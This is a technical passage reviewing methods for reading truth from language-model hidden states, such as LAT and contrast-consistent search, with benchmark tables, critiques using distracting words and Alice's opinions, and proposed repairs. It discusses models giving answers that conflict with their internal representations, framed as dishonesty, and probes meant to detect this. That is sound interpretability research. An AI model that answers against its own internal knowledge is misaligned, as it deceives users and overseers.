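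LAT can be supervised or unsupervised, depending on its last stage. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that researchers use either a supervised probe or principal component analysis for that stage.

### Comparison with few-shot prompting

Zou and colleagues compared LAT with few-shot prompting on five benchmarks, using three sizes of LLaMA-2 model. OpenBookQA tests general knowledge, the two ARC sets contain science questions, and RACE tests reading comprehension. LAT never used more examples than the few-shot prompt, and its accuracy is averaged over ten trials with different examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, with prompting first and LAT second.

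| Benchmark | Examples | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5 | 45.4 / 54.7 | 48.2 / 60.4 | 51.6 / 62.5 | 48.4 / 59.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 7 | 57.8 / 62.6 | 67.3 / 68.3 | 78.5 / 75.1 | 67.9 / 68.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 80.1 / 80.3 | 84.9 / 86.3 | 88.7 / 92.6 | 84.6 / 86.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 53.1 / 53.2 | 59.4 / 64.1 | 67.3 / 79.9 | 59.9 / 65.7 |
| RACE | 2–4 for prompting, 3 for LAT | 46.2 / 45.9 | 50.0 / 62.9 | 52.4 / 72.1 | 49.5 / 60.3 |

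LAT had a higher average than prompting on every benchmark. Prompting scored higher in two cases, the 7B model on RACE and the 70B model on CommonsenseQA, and the two methods scored almost the same for the 7B model on both ARC sets.

The average gaps on OpenBookQA and RACE are large, but those on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Easy are only 0.8 and 1.8 points. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the layout often changed few-shot accuracy by more than these two small gaps, so another layout could easily reverse the order on those two benchmarks.

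The two methods also use different prompts. With a few-shot prompt, the model produces an answer, whereas with the LAT template it is asked about the correctness of a candidate answer, so some of LAT's advantage may come from the change of question. A closer comparison would use the LAT template for both methods, scoring the model's next words in one case and its hidden state in the other.

Nguyen and Leng repeated the experiments on the same models. Most of Zou and colleagues' figures fell within their 95% confidence intervals, but the RACE results for the 13B and 70B models did not. Nguyen and Leng left those two results out of their own comparison. LAT's large advantage on RACE comes entirely from these two models, so that advantage is less certain than the one on OpenBookQA.

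They also replaced the principal component with a sum of differences, all scaled to the same length. Each difference was the right answer minus the wrong one, so every pair needed a label. Average accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 59.2% to 64.2%, while the averages on CommonsenseQA and the ARC sets rose by one point or less. On RACE, the 7B model reached 49.9% and overtook prompting. On CommonsenseQA, the 70B model reached 75.3%, still below the few-shot score of 78.5%.

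Marks and Tegmark also found few-shot prompting a weak baseline, even after they calibrated it by choosing how much more probable TRUE had to be than FALSE for a statement to count as true. For LLaMA-13B, they used five demonstrations, a number they chose by testing several on the city statements. They suggest that features other than truth influence the model's answers. Probes trained only on number comparisons, by contrast, classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy.

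Their result supports the general finding that hidden states can give better answers than a few-shot prompt. It also avoids some problems with the LAT comparison, since their probes used bare statements and were tested on a new topic. But the comparison is uneven because the probes had many more labelled examples than the prompt did.

A probe can beat few-shot prompting without reading anything the model has computed, because the wording of a question or answer may already give away the label. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the score that a predictor can reach from simple features of the input. Garg applied text-only floors to four influential probing studies, including one on truth, and found that some of their claims held up while the text itself largely explained others. Such a floor would be useful for LAT because wrong options in multiple-choice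 tests can differ from right ones in style or length.

### When a small sample selects the wrong feature

Zou and colleagues warn that a small fraction of LAT runs may be much less accurate than average, which they attribute to samples where the first component captures a superficial feature of the examples. A hidden state has thousands of entries, but a benchmark may supply only a handful of pairs. The first component must be a combination of the differences within those few pairs, even if some of those differences are superficial.

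In a set of six pairs, two might differ only in truth and the other four only in whether the answer is a number. If each difference is normalised to length 1, and each kind of difference is positive as often as it is negative, the average difference is zero. A third of the variance then lies along the truth direction and two thirds along the number direction, so the first principal component detects whether the answer is a number.

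A stronger truth signal would not help in this example, because scaling gives every difference the same length. Using labels to choose the sign would not help either, because a number detector with its sign reversed is still a number detector. The researcher might find a better layer, or notice the failure on validation examples and draw a new sample.

If truth and the use of numbers were each evenly split and unrelated to each other, then among hundreds of random pairs, about as many would differ in truth as in the use of numbers. Many pairs would differ in both, and these would push the direction toward whichever feature had the larger effect. More data therefore reduces the risk of an unlucky sample, but it doesn't help when a superficial feature is stronger than truth throughout the dataset.

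### Three sets of examples for TruthfulQA

The main evidence for a consistent concept of truth comes from TruthfulQA. Zou and colleagues used its MC1 version, in which a model must choose the one correct option, and tested the chat versions of LLaMA-2. They found the truth direction from three sources:

- 50 examples from ARC-Challenge, with 25 others for choosing the sign and layer;
- five examples written by LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, with five more for choosing the sign and layer;
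- the six example questions in TruthfulQA's original prompt, each with an added false answer, which also served as the validation set.

They compared LAT with two zero-shot methods. The standard method selects the option the model assigns the highest probability. The other, which they call a heuristic, prompts the model to rate an answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high" and weights the steps by their probabilities. The LAT figures below are means and standard deviations over 15 trials.

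| Model | Standard | Heuristic | ARC examples | Generated examples | Six original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 ± 4.0 | 58.9 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 1.6 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 ± 4.6 | 53.1 ± 1.9 | 54.2 ± 0.8 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 ± 3.6 | 69.8 ± 0.3 | 69.8 ± 0.9 |

LAT did much better than the standard method in every case. It also beat the heuristic in all but one, the 13B model with ARC examples.

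Zou and colleagues attribute the low standard scores largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers that conflict with its internal concept of truth. The heuristic results suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gap, namely the question the model is asked. Asking the 70B model for a truthfulness rating raised accuracy from 29.9% to 59.2% without access to hidden states, which is about three quarters of the difference between the standard method and LAT's best result. The share is similar for the 13B model. Only the 7B model gained almost nothing from the new question, so its hidden states are the best evidence that a model can represent more than it reports when asked.

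The small standard deviations for the six original questions do not show that six other questions would work as well. The questions stay the same in every trial, and Nguyen and Leng report that reordering their answers has only a minor effect on the component. The ARC trials drew new examples each time, and their standard deviations were larger. Much of that spread probably came from the choice of layer, because it fell to between 0.4 and 1.6 points when Zou and colleagues reported the best layer instead of the one chosen on validation examples.

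### Removing the template

A separate test, on wellbeing instead of truth, shows how much LAT depends on its template. Zou and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, and looked for a direction that ranked them. The template asked the model to consider the happiness in each scenario and ended with "The happiness of the scenario is". Accuracy fell sharply when they used the scenarios without the template.

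Without the template, the last token is the end of the scenario, where predicting the next word does not particularly require representing happiness. With the template, the next word should describe the amount of happiness, so happiness is likely to account for more of the variation in the model's representations. The template thus partly substitutes for the labels in a supervised probe by specifying which concept the researcher wants.

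That makes LAT more practical with few examples, but also makes the result harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark found that the model's state at the end of a few-shot prompt already encodes the label word that comes next. LAT reads a similar position, so its direction may represent the answer the model is about to give to the template's question. If so, the direction would be useful for answering questions, but weaker evidence that the model represents truth before it is asked a question.

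### Reading at "truthfulness" or at the last token

A misleading prompt can help separate a judgement about an answer from the model's reply to a user. In such a prompt, a user guesses at random how truthful the answer is, then asks what the model thinks. Zou and colleagues found directions using ordinary prompts and applied them unchanged to misleading ones.

They read the hidden state either at the last token or at the word "truthfulness" near the end of the template. This word comes after the answer, so its hidden state can depend on the answer. LLaMA-2 splits "truthfulness" into three tokens, "truth", "ful" and "ness". The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, first with ordinary prompts and then with misleading ones, using directions from ARC-Challenge examples.

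| Reading position | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "truth" | 52.0 → 49.2 | 56.8 → 56.2 | 69.5 → 63.1 |
| "ful" | 52.4 → 51.8 | 50.6 → 50.6 | 60.4 → 56.6 |
| "ness" | 43.9 → 43.6 | 44.1 → 39.0 | 61.8 → 49.9 |
| Last token | 53.9 → 37.9 | 49.7 → 37.8 | 64.3 → 58.1 |

For the two smaller models, the misleading guess lowered performance by 12 to 16 points at the last token but barely lowered it at "truth" or "ful". The pattern was weaker for the 70B model, where performance fell more at "ness" than at the last token.

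TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge together provide 18 comparisons between one of the three "truthfulness" tokens and the last token. The misleading prompt reduced accuracy by a smaller percentage at the "truthfulness" token in 16 of them, but accuracy under that prompt was higher there in only 12. On ARC-Challenge without the misleading prompt, accuracy was highest at the last token in every model. For the 70B model, it was 77.2% there, compared with 71.9% at the best of the other positions. A researcher who expects misleading context has good reason to probe an earlier token, but may lose some accuracy on ordinary prompts.

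The position also affects how LAT compares with asking the model directly. With the misleading guess, LAT's accuracy on TruthfulQA at the last token fell by 29.7% of its original value for the 7B model and 24.0% for the 13B model, while the zero-shot heuristic's fell by 15.2% and 21.4%. Zou and colleagues describe LAT as less sensitive to the guess than the heuristic, but in those models this was true only when LAT read from a different position.

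One plausible explanation is that the last token mainly encodes the coming reply, which the user's guess probably influences, while the earlier token contains more of the model's assessment of the answer. The tests do not establish this. The user's guess comes before both tokens, so the hidden state at either position could reflect it.

### One concept of truth or one question

Zou and colleagues take the similar TruthfulQA scores from three sets of examples as evidence of a consistent concept of truth. The scores show that the method does not depend on one particular set, and that directions found with science questions transfer to questions about misconceptions. But all three sets used the same template, and the researchers read the model's activations at the same position each time. The scores could therefore be similar because the model was answering the same question in the same way.

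Directions with similar accuracy can still point in different ways. Two directions with 70% accuracy could both be right on as few as 40% of the questions. Nguyen and Leng found an example of this mismatch using the six original TruthfulQA questions. Their labelled direction was only 1.3 to 2 points more accurate than the principal component, but it was much closer in direction to the ordinary difference of means than the principal component was, especially from the middle layers on.

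Later results from other tasks also support a narrower reading. Bao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with statements on several topics and found that it may represent truthfulness separately for different topics, with limited consistency between them. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most of its probes from different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and that they transfer only when their directions align.

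Its threshold for "near-orthogonal" was a cosine similarity below 0.5, which is lenient for vectors with thousands of entries. The probes also weighted largely different entries of the hidden state, but if several entries carry the same information, two probes could rely on different ones and look unrelated. The probes' failures to transfer are therefore stronger evidence against a universal direction than the angles between them are.

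A more direct test of Zou and colleagues' claim would keep the examples fixed and change the template, then compare both the directions and the answers to individual questions. If differently worded questions about truth gave similar directions, a shared concept would explain the similarity much better than a shared prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that even simple instructions to judge correctness changed the geometry of its truth probes and how well they generalised, which is a reason to expect less similar directions.

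## Contrast pairs without truth labels

Zou and colleagues' method finds whatever varies most among its examples. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed a year earlier, instead uses the fact that if "Yes" is the right answer to a question, "No" is wrong. It is trained without truth labels to find a direction that gives the two answers opposite classifications. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to meet this requirement. Researchers later proved that any feature dividing the questions into two groups can meet it equally well, and showed that changes to the prompt can determine which feature CCS finds.

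Most of these experiments use zero-shot templates. The exceptions are a misleading prefix made of unrelated questions and answers, and one experiment with three demonstrations.

### How the search works

CCS starts from contrast pairs, such as the question "Is Paris in France?" answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". The researcher takes the hidden state at the last token of each version and subtracts the average hidden state across all questions with that answer. This is meant to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.

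A linear probe then turns each vector into a probability that the completed text is true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all pairs, of two losses added together:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always assigning 0.5 to both, so the confidence loss requires at least one to be near zero.

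Suppose the probe gives $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$ for the Paris question. The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the total is 0.05. An undecided probe with 0.5 for both would have a total of 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages the two estimates of "Yes",

$$\tfrac12\big(p^+ + 1 - p^-\big) = \tfrac12(0.9+0.8) = 0.85,$$

and predicts "Yes" because the result is above 0.5.

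If the two probabilities were swapped, with 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", the loss would still be 0.05 but the prediction would be "No". The loss is therefore the same for a truth probe and for one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues scored the predictions both ways on each test set and kept the higher accuracy, which uses a small amount of information from the labels. They also describe a way to choose the direction without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the probe, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where the probe puts the joined statement is the false side.

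### Accuracy and sensitivity to the template

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, using about nine zero-shot templates for each. The datasets included film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. The table leaves out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Calibrated answers use a threshold that makes the model choose each label half the time.

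| Method | Mean accuracy | Average standard deviation across templates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot answers | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS scored four points higher than calibrated answers on average, but the difference varied by model. CCS scored 12.7 points higher on T5, 5.7 higher on GPT-J, and about 2 higher on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, but 2.2 points lower on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain would be just under two points.

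The spread across templates fell by about half, as Burns and colleagues claim, but the comparison favours the probe. They trained CCS on all of a dataset's templates at once, after subtracting each template's averages separately, which removed any constant shift that a template caused. The zero-shot answers came from one template at a time. Logistic regression had an even smaller spread, so the stability probably comes more from this preparation and from reading hidden states than from the consistency loss. The main test also used the same templates as the training. In a smaller experiment, they trained on a few pairs in a single template and tested on all the templates. CCS often did well there too, but its results varied widely between datasets.

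### The misleading prefix

CCS would be most useful when a model writes something false that its hidden states contradict. Burns and colleagues tried to create such cases by putting seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt, hoping the models would imitate the errors in their own answers. The prefix gives American life expectancy as 10 years, makes Abraham Lincoln president in 1955 and places the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Some of the questions have no right answer, such as one about the square root of a banana. The table shows accuracy without and with the prefix.

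| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 |

Only UnifiedQA's answers became much less accurate, and the evidence that CCS is robust to misleading prompts comes mainly from that model. GPT-J's answers became more accurate with the misleading prefix. In DeBERTa, CCS lost more accuracy than the model's answers did.

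Even in UnifiedQA, the result depends on which hidden states the researcher uses. The model has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The figures above come from the encoder. With hidden states from the decoder, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers did.

It is also unclear whether the false answers caused the disruption. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and suggest that the prefix may have been unlike the text the model was used to. But several answers in the prefix were numbers, and the prefix made numbers more probable as the model's next word on a film-review task, so the model did imitate the prefix to some extent. The test is decent evidence that irrelevant text can disrupt a model's answers more than its encoder states, but not that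 CCS still works when a prompt makes a model say false things.

### Why any two-way split fits the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, from a team at Google, proves that the loss does not single out truth. Let $f(q)$ be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p^+ = f(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - f(q)$. Then

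$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[f - (1-(1-f))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{f,\,1-f\}^2 = 0,$$

because one of $f$ and $1-f$ is always zero. The averaged prediction is $f(q)$ itself. A perfect truth probe also has a loss of zero, so it can do no better than the letter counter.

A second proof takes any trained probe and reverses its outputs on any chosen set of questions. For the Paris question, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The original confidence loss changes because it rewards only values near zero. The researchers therefore use a symmetric version that also rewards values near one, which keeps the total loss the same.

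The proofs don't show whether a linear probe can compute these rules from real hidden states. A model is unlikely to represent whether a question has an even number of letters, so CCS is unlikely to find that feature. In a forum post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that any success of CCS must come from which features the training favours, not from the logic of the loss. Whether CCS succeeds therefore has to be tested by experiment.

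### Random words, Alice and a professor

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* tested T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B), and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model. The researchers trained each probe from 50 random starting points and compared CCS with two simpler methods applied to the differences within pairs: principal component analysis and k-means, which sorts vectors into a set number of groups, here two.

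In the first experiment, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half, at random. Both versions of a contrast pair had the same word. On Chinchilla, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones, which is chance. Principal component analysis, k-means and a substantial number of the CCS probes instead detected the added word with 100% accuracy. This was a harsh test, because the added word came last, where the researchers read the hidden state.

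The result varied with the dataset and model. Questions about passages gave a roughly similar pattern. In a topic-classification task, however, the right answer accounted for more of the variation in Chinchilla's hidden states than the added word did. The two simpler methods still found the right answer in this task, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the added word, though some CCS probes still learned it.

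The second experiment used a distraction that could plausibly occur in real text. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, then asked for the model's own opinion. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the actual sentiment. This pattern appeared in Chinchilla and T5-11B after one mention of her opinion, but in T5-FLAN-XXL only after several, such as "She says it's clearly positive".

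A third experiment used few-shot prompts on the topic task, each with three demonstrations in which Alice chose between two topics for a passage. She was always right in the ordinary version, but in the altered version she gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, and the demonstrations explained that she was an anti-capitalist. The final item did not state her choice. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies, though CCS did relatively well on the other topics. The two simpler methods kept predicting the real topic.

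This test is the most similar to an ordinary few-shot dataset, but its result is the least well supported. T5-FLAN-XXL did not show the effect, and T5-11B's probes mostly learned whether the topic was a company, even with the ordinary demonstrations. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried the experiment on three models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* and could not reproduce the result, because CCS had high accuracy throughout.

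### What mean subtraction leaves behind

Both versions of a pair contain the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability, and the consistency loss would be high. A reader raised this objection to the Banana result in the comments under Farquhar and colleagues' post, and someone replied that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the label word.

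To see how a combination survives, let $a = +1$ if the prompt ends in "positive" and $-1$ if it ends in "negative". Let $y = +1$ for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one, and let $s = +1$ for Banana and $-1$ for Shed. The completed text is correct when $a$ and $y$ agree, which is when $ay = 1$. Suppose the hidden state is

$$h = m + a\,w + s\,g + ay\,t + as\,z.$$

The terms $m$, $w$ and $t$ again stand for what all prompts share, the label word and correctness. The new terms are $g$ for the added word and $z$ for the combination of label word and added word. If the data are balanced, the "positive" prompts have an average of $m + w$ and the "negative" ones have an average of $m - w$. Subtracting those averages gives

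$$\tilde h^+ = s\,g + y\,t + s\,z, \qquad \tilde h^- = s\,g - y\,t - s\,z,$$

$$\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^- = 2y\,t + 2s\,z.$$

The label word is gone, and $g$ cancels because it is the same in both versions. $z$ remains because it changes sign within each pair, as correctness does. If $t$ and $z$ are perpendicular and $z$ is twice as long as $t$, the variance of the differences is four times as large along $z$. The first principal component is then along $z$, and it separates Banana from Shed. A CCS probe along $z$ would be just as consistent and confident as a truth probe.

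More subtraction of the same kind cannot fix this, because correctness is a combination of the label word and the right answer. A procedure that removed every combination with the label word would also remove truth.

In the Alice experiment, $s$ represents her opinion and $as$ represents whether the label repeats it. Keeping track of repeated words helps a model predict text. The probe may therefore detect only whether two words match, rather than what Alice believes, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* acknowledges.

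The same thing could happen in a few-shot dataset if the demonstrations varied from item to item. Whether the label word repeats the last demonstration's label would also be a combination of two features, the label word and that last label, so mean subtraction would leave it in. With fixed demonstrations, it depends only on the label word, so mean subtraction removes it.

It is less certain how often models represent such combinations. In the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post, one side reported unpublished plots that showed these combinations. The other side had plotted many true–false datasets without noticing any, and said it would be shocking if models represented them in general. Laurito and colleagues cite later observations by Samuel Marks that models do represent them.

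### The loss, the pairs and random probes

The consistency loss also contributes little to the accuracy of CCS. When Burns and colleagues replaced it with the first principal component of the differences within pairs, accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 70.1%. On Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means did about as well as CCS, often with a higher average and always with less variation between runs. Most of the performance therefore comes from building the contrast pairs.

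A short derivation by Laurito and colleagues explains why. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the two versions of a pair along some direction, after mean subtraction, so that both average zero. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the vectors lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. So the direction of greatest variance already tends to have both properties that the CCS loss favors.

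Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested a still simpler alternative, probes with random weights and no training. On some easy datasets, they averaged 75% accuracy. Part of the reason is that a random probe that is right 30% of the time has its answers reversed and counts as 70% accurate, so the average has to be above 50%. If true and false answers are also far apart in the hidden states, many random directions will partly separate them. An accuracy of 75% on such a dataset is therefore no evidence that training helped, and researchers should compare CCS with random probes instead of with 50%.

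Roger tested only UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only on datasets where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so random probes may do worse on other models or datasets. Trained CCS probes still did better than random ones.

Roger also changed the end of the prompt. Adding a full stop after the answer made no difference. Adding "That's right!" or a request for a mark sometimes made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, but didn't affect logistic regression there. CCS was more robust when applied eight layers earlier. UnifiedQA's encoder states were not sensitive to the added text in either layer. Roger speculates, plausibly, that GPT-J's last layer holds mostly what the model needs to predict the next word, and that after "That's right!" the next word no longer depends much on whether the answer was correct.

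### The case for CCS

These results do not show that CCS finds arbitrary features on ordinary datasets. When Burns and colleagues trained it on one task and tested it on others with different label words, it usually did about as well as when trained and tested on the same task. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. Roger found that a single probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each. A feature peculiar to one template, such as an added word, would not transfer like this.

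Burns and colleagues also moved the label word from the end of the prompt to the middle, in a sentence before the review. Using DeBERTa's hidden state at the end of the review, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, while the model's own outputs at that position reached 71.6% after calibration. So at least in this case, CCS worked without a label word in the last position or an informative output.

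In a reply to Roger, one of the creators of CCS accepted the random-probe baseline but disputed how much it mattered, arguing that an increase in accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth and that the success of random directions could mean truth is a prominent feature. Roger had also found at least 20 perpendicular probes with similar accuracy, which he took as a sign of many truth-like features. The CCS creator replied that all 20 might sort the statements in the same way, since many different planes can separate two distant clusters. Another of Roger's results supports this explanation, as accuracy fell to about 50% when he removed the single direction between the average true and average false vectors.

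Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether CCS would find other people's beliefs when the prompt didn't state them. They built a dataset of claims linked to a political stance and expected CCS to pick up that stance, but mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still think their hypothesis is probably right, though the published evidence for it comes from prompts that state an opinion or describe how someone answers.

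The defence works best for balanced datasets with a prominent right answer and no competing pattern. It helps less on new data, where a researcher without labels cannot directly check whether those conditions hold.

### Two proposed repairs

To find distracting features, Laurito and colleagues average the two versions of each pair and cluster the averages. They then remove these features by subtracting the "Yes" and "No" averages separately within each cluster.

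In the model above, the average of the two versions is $m + s\,g$. Truth, the label word and the combination $z$ cancel, so the groups separate Banana from Shed without using the right answer. Within the Banana group, the "positive" prompts have an average of $m + w + g + z$, and subtracting it leaves only $y\,t$. Like ordinary mean subtraction, this works best when positive and negative reviews are balanced, in this case within every group.

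The table shows their results for Mistral-7B on film reviews, as the share of reviews that each probe classified correctly.

| Added text | Method | Ordinary subtraction | Subtraction within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random words | First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 |

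The repair clearly works for random words, though logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. The Alice results are harder to interpret. The principal component hardly improved, and few of the inaccurate CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's opinion. Her presence seems to have made them inaccurate in some other way. In other models, CCS often followed her opinion, but less strongly than in the original experiment.

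Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add a check instead of changing the training. Their method, polarity-aware CCS, takes a statement and an opposing one, in their case a safe claim and a harmful one, and follows each with "Yes" and with "No". A sound probe that accepts one statement should reject the other. Their Contradiction Index measures how far it fails to do so. If $p_1^+$ and $p_1^-$ are the probe's outputs for the first statement and $p_2^+$ and $p_2^-$ those for the second,

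$$\text{CI} = p_1^+\,p_2^+ + p_1^-\,p_2^-.$$

A low value means the probe separates the two statements. A second measure, Polar Consistency, compares agreeing with one statement to rejecting its opposite.

As a control, the researchers replaced "not" in the negated statements with the meaningless "ttt". Scores got worse in models that had separated the statements well, which suggests that the negation mattered, not just the extra word. They tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters on harmful and safe claims, so the results apply to factual truth only by analogy. Their stated aim is to evaluate probes, not to make them more accurate.

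### Choosing a prompt

Neither repair determines which template to use. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* compared three templates on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The plain template was a question about whether an answer was true or false. The "literal" template began with instructions to interpret questions literally, research them carefully and avoid myths. The "professor" template described a Professor Smith who had been given the same instructions. On Chinchilla, the plain template gave the lowest accuracy, especially with principal component analysis and k-means. Differences between templates were less systematic on the other two models, and T5-11B mostly performed at chance.

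Laurito and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another set of statements that includes misconceptions.

| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| First principal component | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| First principal component, subtraction within groups | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
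| CCS, subtraction within groups | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Subtracting within groups changed almost nothing. Laurito and colleagues say that the prompt changes the knowledge feature itself and that there is no distracting feature to remove. But the first row of the table shows that a probe trained with labels did equally well under all three templates, so the hidden states apparently contained as much linear information about truth each time. The instructions may mainly have made that information more prominent, which would affect a method that looks for the most prominent feature much more than a probe trained with labels. Comparing the directions of the three labelled probes would help to decide between these explanations.

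Polarity-aware CCS can rule out some bad prompts. The next table gives the Contradiction Index for ideal probes that track different things, when the first statement is true and the second is false.

| What the probe tracks | $p_1^+$ | $p_1^-$ | $p_2^+$ | $p_2^-$ | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An added word, the same after both statements | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
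| A character's mistaken opinion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Polar Consistency can detect a probe that tracks an added word, because such a probe accepts both a statement and its opposite. It misses a probe that tracks the opinions of a consistently mistaken character, because the index is zero for that probe as well as for one that tracks truth. If one template led a probe to the model's best estimate and another led it to a character's opinions, both probes could pass.

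A researcher could choose the template with the highest accuracy on questions with known answers, but that requires labels, and with labels logistic regression would be more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues accept that labels are probably feasible in many ordinary cases. They had hoped to use CCS on questions whose answers people don't know, where labels are hardest to get. On those questions, the template that scored highest on familiar ones may still produce a probe that detects what people believe rather than what is true.

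## Demonstrations with correct, random and swapped labels

Three demonstrations in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies misled some CCS probes on Chinchilla. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied wrong demonstrations more systematically in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave language models up to 40 demonstrations, changed only the labels, and decoded an answer from every layer. The labels made little difference in early layers, but in later layers the answers began to follow the wrong examples. They didn't train a truth probe, so their results are limited evidence about how wrong labels affect probes.

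### One prompt with three sets of labels

The 11 models had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters. They were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, instruction-tuned versions of those three, four Pythia models and Llama-2-7B. The 14 main datasets cover sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference between sentences, and topic. A further toy dataset asks the model to sort objects into plants, sports and animals. Here is a made-up prompt in that style, with the labels it would have in three conditions:

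| Line of the prompt | Correct | Permuted | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| carrot: | plant | sport | animal |
| tennis: | sport | animal | sport |
| goat: | animal | plant | plant |
| onion: | plant | sport | plant |
| leek: | ? | ? | ? |

With permuted labels, each class takes the label of another class, and this mapping stays the same throughout a prompt. In a two-class task, the two labels are swapped. A model that picks up the pattern will answer "sport" for the leek. Random labels follow no such pattern. In a fourth condition, half the demonstrations had correct labels and half had permuted ones.

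Halawi and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset, each with new demonstrations. They measured calibrated accuracy, which removes any constant preference for one label word, so such a preference alone can't explain a drop in accuracy.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 0.28 lower under permuted labels than under correct ones. It was 0.15 lower under random labels and 0.12 lower when half the labels were correct. For most datasets, the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels widened as the number of demonstrations grew.

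In datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as after none. It was therefore following the pattern of wrong labels rather than being confused by them, because a confused model would have spread its errors over all the wrong labels.

### Decoding an answer from each layer

A language model's last step is to multiply the final hidden state by a matrix, $W_U$, that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The products are scores, called logits, which determine how probable each next token is. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

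$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell),$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before this step. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

For a prompt that expects TRUE or FALSE, the difference between the two logits is

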